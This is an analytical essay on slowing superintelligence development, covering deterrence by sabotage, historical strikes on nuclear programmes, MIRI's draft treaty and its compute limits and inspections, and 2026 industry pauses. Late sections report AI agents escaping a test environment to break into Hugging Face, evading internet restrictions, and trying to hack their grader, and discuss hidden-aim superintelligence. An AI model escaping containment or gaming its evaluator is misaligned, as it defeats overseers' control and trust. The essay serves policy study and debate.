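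Writers also disagree about whether AI projects should remain vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the AI industry to become more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience, combined with mutual restraint, to threats of preventive war. Resilience makes sense if the main danger is a war between the great powers. But it would also protect a reckless project from anyone who needed to stop it, so people who expect misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone have good reason to oppose it.

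Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is useful because governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, and historians have had decades to study some of the results.

### What Iraq did after Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israel was convinced that the reactor supported a secret weapons programme. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the raid succeeded by Israel's own standard but could count as a strategic failure if the goal was to make Israel safer in the long run.

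Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route to a bomb. The new programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons.

Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, explains why the reactor was less dangerous than it looked. Iraq wanted to use it to train scientists rather than to make plutonium for bombs. They would need that know-how if Iraq later acquired a more suitable reactor outside international monitoring. Osirak itself was monitored, and if Iraq had been caught making plutonium illegally, its foreign suppliers would probably have stopped sending fuel.

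Whether the strike bought time depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. If Saddam Hussein would soon have ordered a bomb anyway, losing the reactor may have delayed him by years. If he would have left the scientists to their research, the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence that no weapons programme existed in 1981 supports the second view, but he might have started one later anyway, perhaps during his long war with Iran.

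The 1991 Gulf War, which began after Iraq invaded Kuwait, halted the programme. Israel couldn't have planned on that war in 1981. Braut-Hegghammer also warns in the brief that a strike can give the outside world a false sense of security while the target moves its work underground, so other governments may watch less closely during the years gained.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each one delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They write in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that they began collecting cases after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. They also recorded cases in which governments seriously considered an attack but decided against it.

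The peacetime strikes delayed the targets' programmes, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the attackers often missed or didn't know where the important facilities were. In 1991, for example, the United States and its allies had limited success against Iraq's nuclear plants because they hadn't found them all.

The peacetime result rests on two cases, Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria. Both targets had concentrated their work in one place and relied on foreign help. After the Osirak raid, France refused to assist Iraq's nuclear programme, so some of the delay may have come from losing a supplier. Syria fell into civil war four years after its reactor was bombed, so it is hard to know whether it would have tried again. These cases can show that a strike sometimes causes delay, but they are too few and too different to predict how long another target would need to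 recover.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also describe a paradox, which is that the strikes that delayed a bomb came well before the threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. Braut-Hegghammer suggests why early strikes might work better. A state that has built very little may decide that starting again isn't worth it. One that has mastered the whole process has people who know how to rebuild, powerful officials with a stake in the programme and, after an attack, a new reason to want a deterrent. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, since there are too few cases to test it properly.

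*The Right Tool* (2021) compares force and other pressure with more cooperative policies, using data on many countries from 1945 to 2012. Offers that included lasting peacetime commitments were the most effective way to get states to reverse their nuclear programmes. Coercion sometimes worked, but it often increased the risk of further proliferation. Part of this difference may be because governments save coercion for the most determined states, which are hard to stop by any method. Still, the result fits what happened in Iraq.

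### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. Officials immediately disagreed about how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked within days, put the delay at only a few months. CIA director John Ratcliffe said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. On 2 July, a Pentagon spokesman estimated a delay of one to two years. Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed "many years". Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

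These estimates partly measure different things. Getting a few centrifuges running is much quicker than restoring an industry, and a country that already has highly enriched uranium may not need the whole industry to make a bomb. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. According to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*, this would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Mehr News' *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly said the American strikes destroyed it. But the IAEA can't say how much is left or where it is, as JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium* reports.

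The June war cut short indirect talks between Washington and Tehran that had begun in April. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the text of the latest IAEA report as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes what followed. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency on 2 July. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, after Britain, France and Germany had brought back UN sanctions. By January 2026, inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that were not attacked, but none of the three main sites that were hit.

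Israel and the United States attacked again in early 2026. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that the IAEA had seen no sign of repair or rebuilding at the bombed sites, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). He added that satellite images could not replace inspections, and that only diplomacy backed by IAEA verification could prevent proliferation in the long term.

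Outsiders now know little about Iran's nuclear programme. According to the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, its inspectors have access to almost none of Iran's declared nuclear facilities apart from the Bushehr power plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. The bombing began before they could, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or what condition it's in. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. As Tabnak points out, none of this proves that Iran is making a weapon.

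The lack of visible rebuilding after more than a year counts against the shortest estimates of the delay, at least for the damaged sites. But the second round of attacks makes it impossible to tell how long the first would have delayed Iran, and nobody can rule out secret work elsewhere. The strikes may have both delayed an Iranian bomb by years and made it much harder to notice if Iran were about to finish one.

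### What carries over to AI

An attack on an AI project could make the target more determined, as the attack on Iraq's nuclear programme did. A government that disabled a foreign company's data centre might turn a commercial project into a secret military one, with more money and less contact with outside researchers. Critch's worry about frightened rivals presumably applies even more to a real attack than to a plan for one.

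The value of the delay would depend on the negotiations that followed. If a strike set a project back by three years but set an agreement back by four, the project would be ready before the agreement was. The attacker would then have to strike again, and the target would probably be better hidden. Fuhrmann and Kreps make this point about Iran, whose facilities were already much more spread out than those Israel had destroyed in Iraq and Syria.

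Some other differences make sabotage less promising for AI. Unlike enriched uranium, a finished AI model can be copied onto another computer by its developer or a thief, so destroying the data centre that trained it wouldn't eliminate it. AI projects would also be far more dangerous to attack. The United States considered striking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but didn't. Under MAIM, two nuclear powers would be threatening each other, and Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria provide very little evidence of how such a confrontation would go.

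The supply of AI chips, on the other hand, could make AI projects easier to delay. A developer with a copy of its model still needs a great many advanced chips to train a better one, and only a few companies can make them. Losing access to those companies could delay a project for longer than losing a data centre, much as losing French help made it harder for Iraq to recover. MIRI would therefore put the red lines earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, where outsiders can see what's happening. This would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and it comes close to the kind of ban that a treaty could enforce.

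The stakes also differ. A failed strike on a nuclear programme leaves the world with another nuclear power, which other states can still try to deter, but if sabotage fails to stop a misaligned superintelligence, there may be nobody left to try anything else. A government that believed this would have its own reasons to stop its project, which Saddam Hussein never had, and it might accept inspections to make sure its rival stopped too. A government that saw superintelligence only as a weapon would probably respond to an attack more as Iraq did.

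## A treaty that halts superintelligence until it can be built safely

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that halted the development of superintelligence until people could build it safely, which the team thinks might take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the full text with commentary, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) condenses its fifteen articles.

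The team concedes that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. It imagines them working up to a treaty in stages. They would first jointly promise not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, then set up direct contact between senior officials and give advance notice of large training runs, and only later agree to limits that each side could verify.

### What the agreement would ban and allow

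Developers make AI more capable mainly by using more computation in training and finding better training methods, so the agreement restricts both. It measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report the run in advance, use only approved techniques and need permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
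| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model with about three times as much computation as the upper limit allows. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than ten times the limit. The team chose a low limit because nobody can predict how much computation would produce a dangerous AI.

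To keep developers from evading these limits by gathering chips in secret, each country would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s under monitoring in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² FLOP of training in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.

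The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. A new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

Under the treaty, people could keep using existing AI models, and companies could keep their large data centres. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors tracked the chips. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal, and the technical body could let developers exceed 10²⁴ FLOP for things like self-driving cars. For most AI users, the treaty would be far less disruptive than destroying the world's GPUs.

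### Catching and stopping violators

Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was running an old model or training a new one. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, because chips exchange much more data when training a model than when running a finished one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

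Research is harder to monitor, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of it. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and track where they worked, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum.

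The rules for inspecting suspicious sites at short notice have a weakness. Every member of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, must consent to such an inspection. The council at first consists only of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on a clause that lets any member country act alone against a project that threatens to produce superintelligence.

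Such action could include cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Except in an emergency, a country would first have to try other methods, such as sanctions. It would have to explain its reasons publicly, avoid annexing territory and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The treaty thus keeps the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on, but as a last resort. It also supplies agreed red lines and inspectors to report when someone crosses them, both of which MAIM lacks at the start. The promise not to retaliate is less convincing, because it's hard to imagine an American president citing the treaty as a reason to do nothing if China bombed an American data centre.

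### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. It is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
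- A globally monitored project is ready to proceed with caution.

They leave the details open, and add that world leaders might also want progress on problems such as mass unemployment.

They prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They say a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk but might also be too short. This is a good argument for an agreement that can last for decades, since ending a long halt early is easier than extending a short one against the wishes of people waiting for it to end. But it doesn't show that the halt will need to last that long, and critics complain that the proposal doesn't clearly separate the two claims.

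The critics mainly object that the treaty has no exit plan. They favour a "controlled takeoff", in which governments slow AI development but let it continue in small steps. Developers would build somewhat stronger AIs, keep them under tight control and use them for alignment research. The critics argue that the treaty would gain time but slow the research that could end the halt. Researchers need computing power, money and strong AIs to experiment on, as well as time.

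Defenders reply that a controlled takeoff has no better exit plan, because somebody would still have to judge whether each new AI was safe. The treaty creates an international body that can change the rules once developers produce credible safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system won't cause a disaster. Defenders think specifying now what those arguments must contain would be false precision, and would leave the decision to people who will know more. Critics answer that once the body starts approving stronger AIs, the treaty has become a controlled takeoff.

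The defenders are right that both plans depend on similar judgements, but someone still has to produce the evidence, as the critics point out. Which plan is better depends largely on how long each could last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research under the treaty has a 2% chance each year of making superintelligence safe to build. A controlled takeoff raises this to 10%, but adds a 3% annual risk of catastrophe from the stronger AIs. If each plan also has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, the treaty succeeds 40% of the time and the controlled takeoff about 63%. If the annual chance of collapse is only 0.5%, the treaty succeeds 80% of the time and the controlled takeoff 74%.

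The voting rules create another difficulty. Lifting the halt would require both the United States and China to agree, so either could prolong it indefinitely, and a government that had fallen behind in AI might want to. If the other thought a safe design was ready, it could proceed only by withdrawing from the treaty on twelve months' notice. During that year, the coalition could act to remove the withdrawing country's capacity to build superintelligence, and that country would be obliged to cooperate. A superpower that had decided to build superintelligence probably wouldn't cooperate. A dispute over readiness could therefore cause the treaty to collapse, even if both governments had acted in good faith until then.

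The standard for readiness could also be too high. In an essay on slowing AI development, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns against waiting for formal proof or near-universal agreement. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a halt, and a safe superintelligence might greatly reduce them. If they carry a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe each year, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet this threshold but is less sure about later decades. Reaching an "established consensus" about alignment could take much longer than this comparison would justify, especially given how much people in the field now disagree.

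### Overhang and a sudden restart

AI could advance very quickly after a long halt because of overhang, the unused chips and ideas that can build up in the meantime. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, an AI that now takes 100 times as much computation as the treaty allows could be built within the limit after about four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

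This is why the agreement restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed progress in methods to 20% a year, the same hundredfold improvement would take about 25 years. The technical body could also lower the limits on computation as methods improved, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Chips could pile up even faster. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated, total computing power would increase about 4,000-fold in a decade. The agreement lets the Executive Council cap production at roughly what is needed to replace old chips and expand approved uses a little. But the cap is optional, and if the halt lasted decades without it, any country that withdrew would have an enormous stock of chips.

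A cap would leave the existing chips in place. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country breaking the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition had dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, the country might need a decade or more. They accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using AI, and rely on inspections and the threat of force to compensate.

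Some critics argue that halting for thirty years and then moving very fast would be worse than a slow, steady transition, in which people can learn from each generation of AI before the next arrives. After a long halt, the first new model could be several generations ahead of anything that lawmakers, companies or safety researchers had dealt with. Defenders answer that a coalition strong enough to maintain the halt could also choose a slow restart. It could raise the limit on training tenfold, study the resulting AIs for a few years and then decide whether to raise it again.

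That answer works if the halt ends on purpose, but not if the agreement collapses. Critics who have run wargames of similar arrangements say the arrangements often broke down. With a 3% chance of collapse each year, a halt would have only a 40% chance of lasting thirty years. A late collapse would release a larger overhang than an early one, although alignment researchers would have had longer to prepare. Overhang is therefore a stronger argument against a fragile halt than against a long one.

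Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could hold off dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but doubts that it could do so for decades. At recent rates of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on AI, with fewer chips for experiments. But he sees no easy way for one superpower to be sure that another has no secret research programme.

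Starting later would make all this harder. The agreement concentrates on training because its drafters didn't think the models of August 2025 could contribute much to building superintelligence. Once developers have a model that can, the coalition must also control how people use it, which requires closer surveillance. *The Closing Window* (2026), a later paper from MIRI's governance team, examines this and other developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI by the time they want to.

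### Room for the research the halt protects

Carlsmith argues that, besides stopping AI development, a good regime has to allow the safety research that justifies the delay and approve further development once it is safe enough. He would prefer a series of checkpoints to a single long pause followed by an unrestricted race.

The draft agreement allows part of this. Researchers could study existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations. New training methods would be harder to test, because any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. Someone who invented a better way to train an honest AI could try it only on small models until officials added it to the list. Officials would have reason to hesitate, because a method that makes AIs more reliable may also make them more capable.

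Defenders expect the coalition to give more computing power to a serious team that could show it was unable to make progress otherwise. That seems plausible for a well-known government laboratory, but less so for an outsider with a strange idea that nobody else understands yet.

The more promising this research is, the more harm it does to slow it. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather spend the time on human enhancement, but Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake to abandon technical work and rely entirely on a ban. He especially wants to use AIs as alignment researchers, because human researchers are few and slow. Scher and colleagues reply that early AIs may be unable to solve the problem or may be untrustworthy, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create.

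Approving the next step would also require governments to share secrets. Within one country, a regulator can inspect a company's AI without passing its methods to competitors, but the United States and China have no neutral regulator that both would trust. Carlsmith expects American officials to assume that anything they showed an international body with Chinese staff would soon reach a secret Chinese project. That project would then advance faster, and the halt might have to end sooner.

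The draft already requires developers to disclose the code and data for every monitored run, under safeguards against copying. This may be tolerable during the halt, when the runs are fairly small and use only approved techniques. It would be much harder to accept at the end of the halt, when inspectors would have to examine new methods that could determine which country led the world.

### Who would hold the power

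Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowing AI development is that it could concentrate power dangerously. Because no neutral authority is strong enough to restrain the great powers, enforcement might fall to a single joint AI project, or to one country with overwhelming military strength. Whoever decided when AI development could continue would then also control the most powerful AI. Monitoring researchers would add to the danger, since finding every secret project might require surveillance far more intrusive than tracking chips.

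The MIRI draft avoids the worst version of this because it creates no joint AI project during the halt and gives two rival governments a veto over each other. But these two governments would largely control everyone else's access to advanced chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be refused AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Executive Council could amend the agreement for all members without their votes. Also, one suggested condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored development project, which could become the kind of central project Carlsmith fears.

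Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse. They think that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people would probably control it. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks such an AI is near and its makers could control it. It is less reassuring if the halt lasts several decades, because officials and the public would get used to the monitoring, and the agency that ran it would have an incentive to find reasons to continue.

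Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, making it more transparent and adding sunset clauses, which end an institution's powers on a set date. A sunset clause for the whole agreement would undermine a halt meant to last until the danger has passed. It might be better to keep the limits on chips in place but let the powers to question and track researchers expire every few years unless governments renewed them. The coalition would then risk losing some of its ability to detect secret research, but a government that wanted to keep watching scientists would regularly have to defend the practice in public.

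### How it compares with a pivotal act

The treaty and the plan to burn all GPUs have the same immediate aim of preventing anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty has the advantage of consent, at least from the governments best able to resist. Carlsmith gives an example of why they might want to keep it. Suppose a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If its rival is racing, it has good reason to race too. But if its rival holds back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it may prefer to hold back as well. Each country could then keep the agreement out of self-interest, provided it trusted the other to do the same.

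That incentive disappears if one government thinks the danger is small, and it would do little to win over countries that had no part in the decision. A country that refused to join could still face sanctions or an attack on its data centres, so the treaty reduces coercion but doesn't eliminate it. The drafters hope that Taiwan, home of TSMC, would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

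The treaty would also be more legitimate than an act by a single laboratory, because governments would negotiate it in advance and publish its aims. Voters in democracies could remove the leaders who signed it, though China's citizens could not, and people in smaller countries would have little influence over the Executive Council. Even so, they would have public notice of the treaty, whereas a company acting alone could disable their country's computers without warning.

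A treaty would also be easier to reverse. Officials could raise a limit that proved too strict or allow research banned by mistake, whereas replacing destroyed chip factories would take years and nobody could correct a flawed sovereign AI. But this flexibility also means the halt may not last. A new president could withdraw from the treaty before researchers had finished, while an AI guardian could keep enforcing a halt after every government had changed its mind.

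MIRI's shift towards agreements fits its pessimism about alignment. Yudkowsky's case against weak acts implies that someone would have to make a powerful AI safe before using it to end the race, and MIRI doubts that researchers are on course to do this in time. A treaty avoids the problem because inspectors, police and armies can enforce it without advanced AI. Its supporters still have to overcome the political resistance that made Yudkowsky look for other acts.

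As Mayer pointed out, an effective treaty can be a pivotal act. A moratorium would qualify if it held until people could build superintelligence safely or had made some other lasting arrangement. A thirty-year halt would not qualify if alignment were no better understood at the end of it.

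## Slowing the frontier by months or a year or two

A company can postpone its next model whenever it likes, whereas a treaty like MIRI's would need two superpowers to consent first. In 2026 the leading AI companies began postponing models for weeks at a time, and some of their executives called for a coordinated slowdown that would add a year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous. A year or two is far too short to raise enhanced children or hold a long reflection, but supporters of short delays think a little time could still be enough if it comes late, when researchers have powerful AIs to study and work with.

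### Six months in 2023

The idea first drew wide attention in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and thought governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would agree on shared safety protocols, and outside experts would check that everyone followed them.

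No major laboratory announced a pause in response. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. OpenAI, which had the strongest model, may therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans. It kept improving and selling GPT-4, which the signatories hadn't asked it to stop doing.

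Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), objects instead to its timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, so he thinks that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also thinks nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time.

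His objection works well against a pause for alignment experiments, but less well against what the signatories proposed. People can write safety protocols and train auditors before a dangerous AI exists, though this work takes years. Six months would not have been enough to finish it, but would have been a start, and the industry still needed it in 2026.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the full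 text.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their statement doesn't specify how long a delay would last or what would end it. They wanted the option of slowing down later, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". This allowed people with quite different views to sign. One OpenAI employee wanted the world to be able to impose an indefinite ban at short notice, while another promised to fight against a permanent pause.

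Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the statement. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google and DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the staff totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't work on AI research. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

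MIRI's Nate Soares thought the signatories were "softpedaling". They wanted time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but he doubts that security measures or oversight could hold back an AI that was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz considers the vague wording deliberate and justified, because a blunter statement would have attracted fewer people. Both points seem right. A vague statement is a good way to get governments to develop the means to slow AI development, but somebody still has to decide what researchers must achieve during the slowdown.

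American officials could already hold back a finished model. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another after officials judged its abilities too similar to those of Anthropic's models. But a company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so delaying a release does little to slow the automated AI research that worried the signatories.

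### Pauses after a security failure

Earlier that month, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier development (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). It announced on 18 August that it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards for its actions) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

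In September, OpenAI paused the remaining training and testing in which its most capable models could use outside tools, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. According to the Associated Press, it planned to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place.

These pauses resemble an airline grounding its planes after an accident. The company has found a specific fault and can start again once it has fixed it, so a few weeks may be enough. But keeping today's agents inside a test environment is a much smaller task than making a superintelligence safe to release. Axios also quotes Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A company that shared this view would have reason to pause for longer than two weeks.

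### An extra year or two

In September, Amodei proposed a longer and more general slowdown. He had concluded that AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

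Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants companies to operate more carefully, learn more about what happens inside their models and test them for longer. He doesn't want them to stop training. If critical capability would otherwise arrive in two years, a one-year delay would mean progressing at two thirds of the current speed, and a two-year delay would mean progressing at half.

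His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones that both sides can verify.

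Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The second is legally awkward because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. The third had a poor start. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

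Under Amodei's plan, companies would take "adequate time" to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so, with no single exit condition. This is close to the series of checkpoints that Carlsmith prefers to one long pause. The plan depends on evaluators seeing enough to disagree with the company, and by December there was some doubt that they could. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the access that companies have given but says it falls short of what they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

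### What Anthropic did next

In a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover this, or say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

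Anthropic also announced two delays of its own. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, it postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's security guardrails. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. If the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

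This is a minimum term followed by a test, the combination that would have suited Goertzel's guardian. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the test has been met. It loses revenue and some of its position in the race with each further week, so its managers have a reason to decide in January that it has been.

The second delay is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short this is. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50 km/h. After the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

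A rough calculation supports him, at least at present speeds. Suppose each generation of models takes four months and there are six more generations before AI becomes critically dangerous. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks to those two years. To add a full year, each wait would have to last about two months. The 12 weeks is an upper limit, because the company's older models could continue the research during each wait.

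But a fixed wait slows AI development more as progress gets faster. If AIs could build each successor in 14 days, a 14-day wait would halve their speed. That suits Amodei's stated purpose of preventing runaway self-improvement, though it won't provide the extra year or two he thinks alignment needs.

### Why a late month could beat an early year

The case for such short delays rests mainly on the hope, which Carlsmith shares, that AIs will do most of the alignment research. If they can, the value of a month's delay depends on how capable they are when it begins. A commenter Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, and still thinks a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. But after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, he now thinks six more months might decide the outcome.

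For example, suppose a company's AIs do as much research as 1,000 people, and the company normally assigns 5% of this to alignment. In two months, it gets 100 researcher-months of alignment work. If it pauses development for two months and assigns 80% to alignment, it gets 1,600, which would otherwise have taken 32 months. The same pause earlier, when its AIs could do the work of only ten people, would have produced 16 researcher-months. Bostrom also favours pausing late, for reasons that depend more on the harm delay causes.

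Most of the gain in this example comes from moving the AIs to different work. A company that stopped one training run but left its AIs looking for better training methods would gain much less, and would restart with a larger overhang. The company in the example also has to keep enough chips running for the alignment research.

The gain could be smaller because experiments take time however many AIs are waiting for the results, as with the uploaded researchers, and because people have to decide which results to believe. If the company's staff could properly check only 200 of the 1,600 researcher-months of work in two months, they would have to delay using the other 1,400 or take them on trust. Using AIs to check one another would help only if they didn't share flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people would accept a convincing but wrong solution.

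Rivals also gain more from each month of a late pause, because AIs that speed up alignment research can speed up a rival's development just as well. A company that pauses late may fall further behind in two months than it would have in a year at an earlier stage. This is a reason to want a late pause to cover everyone.

### What fixing known failures would prove

AIs will probably be most useful against alignment failures that people have already noticed. The agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Researchers can build tests for that behaviour, have AIs try hundreds of changes to the training process and keep whichever works best. Success would be valuable, partly because it would make the AIs more trustworthy researchers.

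It would not show that AIs can align a superintelligence. Researchers choose to work on failures they can detect and measure, and they can try again when a fix doesn't work. A superintelligence with hidden aims might give them nothing to measure until it was too late to try again. One signatory from Google DeepMind said that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet "whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

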